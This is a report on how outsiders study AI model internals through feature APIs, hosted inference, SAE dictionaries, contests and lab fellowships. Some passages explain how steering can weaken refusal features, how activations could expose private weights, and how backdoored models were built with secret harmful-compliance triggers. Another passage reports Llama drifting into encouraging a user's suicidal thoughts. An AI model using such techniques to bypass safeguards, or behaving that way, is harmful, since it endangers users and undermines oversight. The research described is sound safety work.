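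Neuronpedia has been more durable. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2. For a while it was a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that about half of the roughly 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. Neuronpedia shifted to serving researchers in early 2024. It now covers around 40 open-weight models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek V4 Flash, with dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, universities and individual researchers. Anthropic is one of its funders.

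The site has also become faster. In August 2026, Lin released the engine that runs it, which processes DeepSeek V4 Flash at over 40 times the rate of a widely used open library. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing: interp-engine* that this speed allows Neuronpedia to host larger models and raise its usage limits. The site's code and data have been public since March 2025, so a researcher can run a private copy with a different model, and others could revive the service if it closed.

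The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs researchers' experiments on models it hosts, rather than sending them features. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. A researcher uses a library called nnsight to write ordinary Python code that states which activations to read or replace and what to calculate from them. The library records these instructions as a graph and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model that is already loaded. Researchers can first try the same code on a small model on their own computer.

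NDIF is much more flexible than a feature API because it gives users access to activations, gradients and parameters. They can train a probe, switch off a component or calculate a J-lens without relying on an SAE somebody else trained. Access is free, and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *NNsight*. Since October 2025, a tool called Workbench has let people explore a model with 405 billion parameters without writing code. The services overlap, because Neuronpedia has used nnsight to run several of its models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

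NDIF hosts open models, although Bau (2024) presented it partly as a response to closed ones in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*. Its main achievement is to make open models affordable to study for people who could already have downloaded the weights but had nowhere to run them.

### Dictionaries to download

A researcher with enough hardware can download a dictionary instead of relying on a host. The most comprehensive set is Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Users can choose dictionaries with about 16,000 or 256,000 features at most layers, and with up to a million at four layers of each model. They can also choose how many features are active on a typical token, from about 10 to 150. Each dictionary has separate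 versions for the base model and the model trained to chat.

Few outsiders could have produced Gemma Scope 2 themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to build it, many times the number in the Gemma models.

Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes a far smaller release, with one SAE for each model, at layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model. These SAEs have outlasted the API that Goodfire built around them. Neuronpedia began hosting the 70B version in November 2025, three months before the API's deprecation notice, and still lists it.

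Downloading a feature dictionary gives researchers the feature directions themselves, which they can use in any experiment and which nobody can later withdraw. But they have to supply the computing power and software. Downloading also works only for open-weight models, since a dictionary is of little use without the model's activations. A lab that wanted outsiders to study a private model would have to run the model for them.

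### The cost of serving raw activations

A host has a practical reason to send features instead of activations. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each produces a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that makes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

A conversation of 1,000 tokens fits into a few kilobytes as text, but its activations take up 1.3 gigabytes. Goodfire's SAE for the same model has 121 active features on an average token. Allowing four bytes for each feature's number and two for its strength gives:

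121 × 6 bytes = 726 bytes per token

The list of features is about 1,800 times smaller than the activations from all 80 layers, mostly because it covers only the one layer that the SAE reads. It is about 23 times smaller than that layer's activations, which take up 16 kilobytes per token. A host that returns only the ten strongest features needs 60 bytes per token.

The size of activations matters most to researchers who want to train their own SAE, because they need activations from an enormous amount of text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Uncompressed activations from all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B would take up 3.9 petabytes for the same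 number of tokens.

Besides storing activations, a host has to work out which token of which request each one belongs to, because the software that runs large models quickly merges requests from different users into one batch and splits long prompts into pieces. Copying activations off the graphics processors can also slow the model down. Goodfire modified the software to copy them in the background and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors. At that rate, ten such machines could collect the whole set in six hours.

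NDIF avoids much of this traffic by running the calculation on the server that hosts the model. A probe that runs there, for example, can return a single number per token. This doesn't help people who need to keep the activations, but many experiments need only a summary of them.

### What each output could reveal about a private model

The cheaper outputs also tend to give less away, although the size of an output isn't a reliable guide to how sensitive it is.

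| Output | Size for Llama 3.3 70B | What the same output could reveal about a private model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 2 bytes per token | Whether the model represents a given property |
| Steered text | A few bytes per token | How a feature affects behaviour, including which features weaken safeguards |
| Labels and strengths of active features | Under 1 KB per token | Which concepts the host has found, and when the model uses them |
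| Activations at one layer | 16 KB per token | The width of the model, and enough material to train SAEs and probes elsewhere |
| Activations at all layers | 1.3 MB per token | The number of layers, and a detailed target for training an imitation |
| Gradients at all layers | 1.3 MB per token for each output studied | How strongly each part of the model influences that output |
| Weights | 140 GB in total | The whole model |

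Feature strengths reveal much less if the host keeps the feature directions private. An outsider who has the directions can put the strengths through the SAE's decoder to approximate the original activation. If a lab published the directions and its feature API returned every active feature, users could therefore reconstruct approximate activations for the layer the SAE was trained on.

Activations from the last layer are especially revealing because they can expose some of the model's weights. The unembedding matrix converts the normalised activations into token scores, so someone who had both could recover the matrix by solving a set of linear equations. For a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough, apart from rounding errors and a possible rescaling.

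A service like NDIF would need the tightest controls because it lets users read a model's parameters. This is harmless when anyone can download them, but on a private model a script could copy out the weights a little at a time. The host would have to restrict what users' code can read and how much it can return.

Steering carries a different risk, because a user who finds the features behind a model's refusals may be able to weaken them. Goodfire expected researchers to use steering to provoke jailbreaks and uncover extra capabilities, and saw this as a good way to test models. A company that offered steering on a much more capable model would have to decide which users to trust with it.

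### Anthropic's steering experiment

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab to have let outsiders steer features inside its own production model. It first did so in May 2024, when it put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Users could talk to the model, but they couldn't choose a feature or change its strength.

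A more flexible version followed within weeks. Albert (2024), Anthropic's head of developer relations, told a developers' conference in *What's new from Anthropic and what's next* that a few beta testers were trying a steering API that let them turn features up or down themselves. Albert hoped to offer it to more developers "in the very near future".

Under the terms of Anthropic's sign-up form, testers would be able to steer only a subset of Claude's features, and Anthropic warned that it couldn't admit everyone who applied. It could monitor what testers did and withdraw their access at any time for any reason. Testers had to agree not to use steering in products for customers or as a way around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic promised documentation and example code, but didn't mention access to activations or to the dictionary itself in the form.

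That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported mixed results from tests of 29 features related to social bias and politics. The model's general ability held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. But features often had effects that their labels did not suggest. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias across that range raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Some features were more useful. One for neutrality and impartiality reduced bias in all nine categories tested, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt produced effects about as strong and as well targeted as steering did.

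There is no public sign that Anthropic ever opened the API to all developers, and it has not explained what happened to the beta. Given the results, one plausible reason is that few developers would want an unpredictable tool that worked about as well as a prompt. Concerns about misuse or secrecy could explain this equally well. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, according to the AI Tools History Archive. Researchers had fitted the SAE to that model's activations, so offering the same service on a newer Claude would have meant training a new SAE and labelling its features.

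Since then, labs have mostly shared their interpretability tools on open models. Anthropic's recent demonstrations on Neuronpedia, including one that limits how far a model can drift from its usual assistant character, run on models such as Llama. Google's dictionaries are for Gemma, not its flagship, Gemini. This lets outsiders learn a lab's methods, but not check what the lab found in its own model.

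### Studies that used the services, and the limits they met

Ember's best-documented results came from Goodfire itself. In one demonstration, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using three features of Llama 3.1 8B, including "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". This shows that a feature API can support a simple classifier, but not that independent researchers learned much from Ember.

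Evidence of outside use is clearer for Neuronpedia. Giuseppe Birardi used the circuit tracer it hosts to study how a model answers questions about US state capitals. Birardi tested features with short prompts and grouped those that responded to the same concept. These groups were easier to interpret than ones based on geometry alone. Features in early layers tended to be general, while many in late layers helped produce a particular word. Andy Arditi and a co-author used the site to share their reproduction of earlier work on "misaligned persona" features in Llama and Qwen. When Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced this in November 2025, readers could steer the Llama features but only browse the Qwen ones.

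Such gaps are common because every function a host adds takes computing power and staff time. At one point, visitors to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page could browse Gemma Scope 2 features but not run their own text through the model, though they could request this. Neuronpedia launched Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of four prompts per batch and 256 tokens per prompt, and added steering ten days later.

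Usage limits also rule out some kinds of study. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, which is plenty for exploring a feature by hand. Anthropic's evaluation used 29 features at nine strengths and took ten answers per question. On Neuronpedia, asking only 100 questions for each combination of feature and strength would take 26,100 requests, or more than four days, even with one answer per question.

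The host's choice of layer can also affect the results. Goodfire suspected that some of its features failed to respond to steering because the model represents the concept across several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of it. Ember's users had only one SAE per model and could not test this. A researcher with Gemma Scope 2 could compare neighbouring layers or use its dictionaries that span several layers.

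Shutting down a service does the most harm when researchers had no other way to access the model. Researchers who used Ember have to rewrite their code, but they can still get Llama and Goodfire's dictionary. Anthropic's beta testers used a private dictionary for a private model that the company has since retired, so other researchers can no longer repeat their experiments.

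## Bounties, prizes and competitions

A contest requires less from its sponsor than a hosted service does. The sponsor publishes a model and a question, and rewards whoever answers best. For this to work, the sponsor has to state the task in advance, score entries in a way that is hard to game, and offer a prize worth the entrants' effort.

Scoring is the hardest part of running an interpretability contest, because an explanation of a network can look right and be wrong. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that the organisers had secretly trained to answer "punching bag" when an image contained a potted plant. One entrant said the trigger was boxing gloves, and a judge who didn't know the answer might well have accepted this. Organisers usually avoid the problem by building a known answer into the network, as here,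 or by asking for a number they can measure themselves.

### Recovering a secret rule

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posted two puzzles, each with a small trained network. Entrants had to recover the secret rule Casper had used to label the network's training data and explain how the network worked. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* argues that researchers too often tested their methods on models and tasks they had picked themselves. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles sooner than Casper expected.

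The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, with about 96% accuracy. Entrants had the network, the pictures and some hints, including an image of a handwritten 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked backwards from the output:

1. They recorded the activations of the 200 neurons just before the output and plotted them in two dimensions. The pictures formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms.
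2. For each neuron, they generated the picture that activated it most. The neurons behind one arm responded to a shape like a 1, and those behind the other arm to its negative, with dark and light swapped.
3. They placed the hint on the plot. It landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the other arm.
4. They guessed that the network puts a picture in class 1 if it strongly resembles either the hint or its negative. A formula built on this guess agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures.

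A match like this could be a coincidence, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested the explanation by disabling neurons. They had identified 48 detectors for the 1, 31 for its negative, and 121 neurons that did nothing. Setting detectors to zero gave misleading results, because the negative detectors normally have values below zero, and zeroing them made the network assign almost every picture to class 1. They instead set each neuron to its lowest recorded value. Disabling the 31 negative detectors this way reduced the network to guessing on pictures that resembled the negative, but barely affected its performance on pictures that resembled the 1. Disabling the 48 detectors for the 1 had the opposite effect.

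Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, in which they replaced every neuron's activation with its activation on a different picture that should be equivalent if the explanation was right. The network still gave the same answer for 93% to 94% of pictures.

Casper's actual rule added up the differences in brightness between a picture and the hint, pixel by pixel. Pictures at a small or large distance went into class 1, and those at a medium distance into class 0. This sounds different from the winners' formula but is almost the same. Let x be the brightness of a pixel in the picture, from 0 to 1, and c the brightness of the same pixel in the hint. If every c is either 0 or 1, then:

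distance = Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2·Σx(c − ½)

The last sum is the similarity score Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used. Since Σc never changes, a medium distance always means a medium score. The match is approximate because the hint has some grey pixels.

The contest had flaws even though the answers were known in advance. One person worked out the rule from the hint by playing with the network, without using any interpretability, and Casper regretted giving the hint. The second puzzle had a more basic problem, because a planted answer is a fair test only if the network has learned it. The network, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it did so but argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's rule from it, because it had filled in labels from nearby examples instead of learning the rule. Casper accepted this as a qualified win.

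### Finding planted trojans

The punching-bag network came from a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The network contained 16 trojans, hidden flaws that each make it give a wrong answer when its input contains a certain trigger. For the 12 trojans whose triggers were public, entrants produced pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger, and 100 people tried to pick it from eight options. An entry scored well only if it helped people pick the right trigger. Random guessing would score 12.5%, and the best earlier method had reached 49%.

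Jieun Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to make patches that fooled the network, with a penalty for patches that looked like the wrong answer. Without the penalty, the generator could have made a picture of a punching bag, which would make the network answer "punching bag" without revealing anything about the trojan.

The other four triggers were secret, and entrants could use any method to find them. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, a researcher at Oxford, identified all four. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a network is to a concept described in words, and Nicolson used it to look for concepts that affected the trojaned network more than a normal one. Triggers based on an image's style, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard for people to identify with any entrant's method.

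Another SaTML contest, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), used five versions of Llama 2 7B, each with a secret phrase that made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants searched for the phrases, and a separate model scored the resulting responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The winning team scored −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the real phrases and 12.0 for no phrase.

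On one of the five models, the winners' phrase worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. They had found a weakness that the organisers hadn't planted. An automatic score doesn't show whether entrants have found the planted weakness or another one, which matters if the aim is to find out what somebody did to a model.

None of the 12 valid entries relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's internal workings. Access to internals still helped the two best teams, which compared the weights of the five models to narrow their search, much as Nicolson had compared a trojaned network with a normal one. Rando and colleagues caution that a real investigator is unlikely to have several near-identical models with different trojans. A lab that keeps earlier versions of its own model might be able to make a similar comparison, but an outsider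 usually could not.

### Estimating behaviour from weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, opened its White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and estimate its average output over random inputs. The task needs no planted answer because the organisers can measure this average as precisely as they like by running the network many times. Entrants have to get close to it with much less computation.

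A single neuron shows why weights can help. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its average output is:

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

An estimate from running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3. In deeper layers, the inputs are no longer independent or normally distributed, so an exact calculation becomes impractical and errors build up from layer to layer.

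ARC hopes that similar methods could eventually show whether an AI system would undermine human control in some rare situation, which testing might never reveal. It started with random networks because even those remain hard to analyse. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, scores each entry with this formula:

score = squared error × max(floor, computation used ÷ computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. The floor stops inaccurate methods from winning by using very little compute. For the final ranking, AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen entry on networks nobody has seen.

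ARC expected the best possible methods to work from the weights alone. In the warm-up round, on networks with eight layers, the leading entries appeared to build on ARC's own analytical method. Phase 1 used 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One analytical entry cut the error at the last layer by 77% compared with a version of ARC's method, but its error was still about eight times that of a good sampling method. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give analytical methods a better chance.

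Even this score could be manipulated. ARC warned at the start that entrants could hack the software that counts their computation. When Phase 1 closed, the organisers removed two entries with implausibly low errors from the top of the public leaderboard. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a participant wrote with help from a language model, notes that no published technique could account for those scores and that the organisers gave no technical explanation. It is therefore unclear whether anyone cheated. Phase 2 banned all computation outside the counting software.

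Ranking by score also gave entrants little reason to explain their methods. An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), cites a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers tried two remedies. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* makes open-source code a condition of winning any prize, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding. ARC awards those prizes at its own discretion, so they depend on human judgement.

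### Reasoning, code and shared benchmarks

Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses large reasoning models that teams submitted to a mathematics competition, instead of toy networks. Entrants build a system that takes a model and a problem and classifies the model's answer as robust or reliant on a spurious pattern. They receive the models and reports on how they were trained. Those who submit a one-page proposal can also get up to 128 high-end graphics processors. Few independent researchers could otherwise afford work on this scale.

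The organisers label a model spurious if controlled changes to a problem show that it relies on such a pattern, and robust if it passes all their checks. The spurious label has direct evidence behind it, but the robust label is weaker because a model might rely on a pattern nobody tested. The scoring would then penalise an entrant who detected that pattern. The organisers set a deadline of 25 October 2026 for entries and scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

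Martian, an AI company, has offered the largest prize, $1 million for interpretability research, with a focus on how models write code. It wants explanations that are causal, useful in practice, general, and applicable to frontier models. Martian chose code partly because people can test it, but running a program shows only whether the code works, not whether an explanation of how the model wrote it is correct. The offer covers grants for promising research and awards for finished work, which makes it closer to a funding programme than a bounty with a fixed task.

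Academics also run contests without large prizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two tracks that use a common benchmark. One compares methods for finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, and the other compares methods, including SAEs, for turning activations into understandable concepts.

| Contest | Prize or reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casper's puzzles, 2023 | $1,500, which the winners asked to have donated to AI Safety Support | Heimersheim and Hobbhahn won both |
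| SaTML image trojans, 2024 | Co-authorship of the results paper | Yun's team set the record; two of five entries found all four secret triggers |
| SaTML language-model trojans, 2024 | $7,000 for the top three, plus travel and computing grants | A team called TML won, ahead of Krystof Mitka and a team called Cod |
| Martian's prize | $1 million | No winners found |
| ARC's estimation challenge, 2026 | $50,000 in Phase 1 and $100,000 in Phase 2 | Phase 2 closed on 17 October; no winners found |
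| AIMO Interpretability Challenge, 2026 | Access to models and computing power | No results found |

The last three rows are based on web searches up to early December 2026. A participant in ARC's contest had said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

### Bug bounties and use by labs

Labs' own bug bounties avoid most of these scoring problems. They pay people to find failures, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The lab can check a report by running the prompt again, and nobody has to explain why it works. Because participants don't see the model's internals, a lab can let them test a private model, but their reports may show that a safeguard fails without showing what in the network caused the failure.

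Interpretability contests give entrants full access to internals, but only those of toy networks, open-weight models or models that other competitors built. A lab could run such a contest on a private model by planting an answer in it and letting outsiders examine its activations. Anthropic has shown that a lab can plant such an answer. In its auditing game, teams searched a model for a hidden objective.

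Some contest results have led to further research. *TextCAVs* (2024) applied Nicolson's method to a model trained on chest X-rays, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, cites the SaTML image contest. But the contest reports, *TextCAVs* and the web searches show no case of a frontier lab using a prize-winning interpretability result on its own models. The searches did not cover the trojan-detection contests at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and a lab could have used a winning method without disclosing it.

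## Lab fellowships

In a fellowship, the lab pays researchers from the start, gives each one a staff mentor and has a say in what they study. Contest entrants, by contrast, usually work unpaid, and most win nothing. Anthropic's fellowship programme is the main example in interpretability and produced the J++ lens, among other methods. Newcomers in the programme can work closely with people who study Claude's internals, but they generally don't see those internals themselves.

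### From application to paper

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a six-month pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. The programme now takes several cohorts a year for four months each. By June 2026 it had grown to five workstreams, as Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Two cover AI safety and security, and the other three cover machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

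Applicants go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They need to be fluent in Python and have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, since Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. They don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Anthropic reports that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well.

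Anthropic's researchers then pitch project ideas. Each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor who proposed it. The project has to fit Anthropic's research priorities and should lead to public output, usually a paper. For the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper.

Anthropic's job description for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year. The amount has since risen in at least one workstream. For economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, Anthropic offers $4,615 a week, or about $240,000 a year.

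Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. What this buys depends on the price of renting graphics processors. Assuming $3 an hour for an H100, a widely used high-end model, the budget covers 5,000 hours a month, enough to keep about seven of them running day and night. The SAE from one fellow's project, described below, took four H100s an hour and a half to train:

4 × 1.5 hours × $3 = $18

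At that rate, a month's budget would pay for more than 800 such SAEs, or more than 400 at twice the price. It would not cover a collection as large as Gemma Scope 2, but a fellow testing an idea on a mid-sized open model is unlikely to run out of money.

### What fellows can see of Claude

Access is a tighter limit. In the 2026 job description, Anthropic tells applicants that they will "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. Fellows can therefore send prompts to Claude, as any customer can, but shouldn't expect to read its activations. In the projects described below, the fellows studied the internals of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and used Claude for jobs such as labelling features and grading answers.

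The word "primarily" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic advertises two related programmes with more access. The *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* programme offers experts in fields such as philosophy and law "access to frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling". The Anthropic Residency is for professors, founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety, and Anthropic says residents will "work with frontier models". Neither advertisement mentions activations or weights, and working with a frontier model could just mean using it through an API. Anthropic may also have given individual interpretability fellows more access without advertising it.

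Fellows benefit from what their mentors know about Claude. A mentor who has tried a method on a production model can tell the fellow where it fails, and the fellow can then look for a solution using an open model, which is how turn-averaged SAEs came about.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in plain language. The method generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

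persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

If a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for frank ones, the vector for flattery would be the difference, (2, 0). Subtracting half of it from an activation of (3, 1) gives (2, 1), midway between the two averages. Researchers can also monitor the trait without changing the model, by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. They can also use the vector to counteract a trait that a model has picked up by accident during fine-tuning.

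A difference between averages captures everything that separates the two groups of responses, so if the flattering responses also tended to be longer, the vector would partly represent length. Other researchers have still extended the approach, extracting ten vectors, two for each of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combining them to control several traits at once.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to study whole characters. Lu was an Anthropic fellow who also had affiliations with MATS and Oxford, and three of the four co-authors worked at Anthropic. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five prompts per role and 240 questions produced 1,200 responses for each role. After discarding the responses in which the model had not taken on the role, the researchers averaged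 the activations to get role vectors. They then compared these with the model's normal behaviour:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

This direction was close to the role vectors' main direction of variation, which in all three models ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it was very similar in each pair of models, with correlations above 0.92.

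Lu and colleagues used the axis to track how models behave in long conversations. For each of four topics, they had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

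Drift makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. When the researchers gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, the model's distance from its usual assistant character correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the model's position along the axis. They call this activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

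h_new = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, an activation of (5, 4) is already above the minimum and stays the same, while (1, 4) is 2 below it and becomes (3, 4). Ordinary steering would have shifted both. The researchers applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is a large effect for such a simple change, but the jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models, so a reduction of that size still leaves at least a quarter of attempts succeeding. Lu and colleagues also used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new jailbreaks.

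### Turn-averaged SAEs

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both rely on averaging activations over a whole response. The persona-vector work led another fellow, Kevin Der, and two Anthropic researchers to try the same thing with SAEs. They wanted to solve a problem Anthropic had met while auditing its own models. An ordinary SAE works token by token, so a 1,000-token response with 128 active features per token yields 128,000 feature strengths, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic's interpretability team had tried to pick out the relevant features for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card by comparing contrasting prompts, but *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still describes the process as "unwieldy".

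Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over one turn of a conversation and train the SAE to rebuild the average:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n) / n

The SAE stays the same, but it now gives 128 features for the whole turn, however long the turn is. Averaging also removes much of the detail about individual words. Suppose three tokens have the activations (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (0, 1), where the first number depends on the word and the second on the tone of the response. Their average is (0, 1), which keeps only the tone.

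The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, using about 1.6 million turns from real chatbot conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind.

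Der and colleagues picked that example because it showed the contrast well, so their tests on 2,000 unseen turns are better evidence. In a discrimination test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read descriptions of a turn's features and tried to pick the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, since a rare word is often enough to identify a text. In a coverage test, Claude compared two lists of features with a summary of the turn and chose the more complete list. It chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time according to *Circuits Updates*, or 79.7% according to the paper.

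The coverage result depends heavily on Claude, which labelled the features, wrote the summaries and judged the comparison. The summaries had 24 fields covering things such as content and voice, which suits broad features. As a check, the researchers used a different model to measure how similar the feature descriptions were to the summaries. Turn-averaged features again scored highest, but by a much smaller margin (0.663 against 0.617 for the ordinary SAE that had done best at discrimination).

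For someone auditing a long conversation, the reduction in volume may matter more than these scores. Der and colleagues used turn-averaged features to draw an attribution graph, a map of how features in one layer influence features in later layers. For a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, and SAEs at four layers, they compare the number of possible nodes:

- **One list of features per token:** 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000
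- **One list per turn:** 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120

They tried this on a 14-turn conversation in which Qwen first refused a user's requests, then complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. The graph traced the nonsense back to a feature for jailbreak attempts and, before that, to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. An ordinary SAE led instead to features such as "JSON", a data format. The researchers selected the important part of the graph by hand, so this account may be simpler than the actual computation. When they changed features directly in 300 other conversations, the graphs' predictions agreed with the observed effects, though less closely for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones.

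Anthropic's team writes that it is "generally excited to use" turn-averaged SAEs for auditing, though this doesn't mean anyone has run them on Claude. Its interest shows that a lab can give fellows a problem and get back a possible solution.

### Publication and hiring rates

More than 200 people have taken part in the programme since early 2025. In its autumn 2026 call for applications, Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company full-time. It gave higher figures in the earlier job description for the mid-2026 cohorts, saying that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers and over 40% received a full-time offer.

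These figures aren't comparable enough to show that the programme has got worse. Not everyone who receives an offer accepts it, so 40% with offers and 35% hired could describe equally successful cohorts. "Produced papers" and "published work" may also mean different things, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. The 80% figure seems to come from a small group. Rumage attributes it to the first cohort, and in the listing for January 2027 it describes "one of our earlier cohorts". All these percentages cover the whole programme, so they can't be used to tell how interpretability fellows did.

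They also don't show how much difference the fellowship made. Anthropic selects people for their ability to do research, and some would have published without its help. If half of those admitted would have produced safety research anyway, the programme would account for only 15 of the 65 percentage points. Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the real share, because the company has given no figures for a comparison group. Because every project aims for a public output, the publication rate reflects how many fellows finish more than how good their work is.

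The hiring rate is easier to interpret and shows that Anthropic regularly recruits through the programme. Hiring transfers knowledge in a way that papers can't, because a fellow who joins the staff understands which experiments failed and why, and can continue the work on Claude. Researchers elsewhere then no longer see whatever the company keeps private. Some knowledge also moves the other way. Anthropic says that many other fellows now work on safety at other organisations, but gives no number.

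### Programmes at other labs

The fellowship Goodfire announced for autumn 2025 was closer to a temporary job. Goodfire asked fellows to spend three months in its San Francisco office and contribute to its core projects, each with a senior researcher as a collaborator. It covered all the computing they needed and offered exceptional fellows a chance to stay on. Fellows could produce a product or a piece of infrastructure instead of a paper, so their work might be useful to Goodfire without becoming public.

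OpenAI (2026) started a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in September. Fellows have OpenAI mentors but no access to internal systems. OpenAI's list of priority areas, which it says is incomplete, includes robustness and the oversight of AI agents but not interpretability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the program hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. Fellows who can't see internal systems can't replace staff who can. The fellowship runs until February 2027, so it is too early to judge its results.

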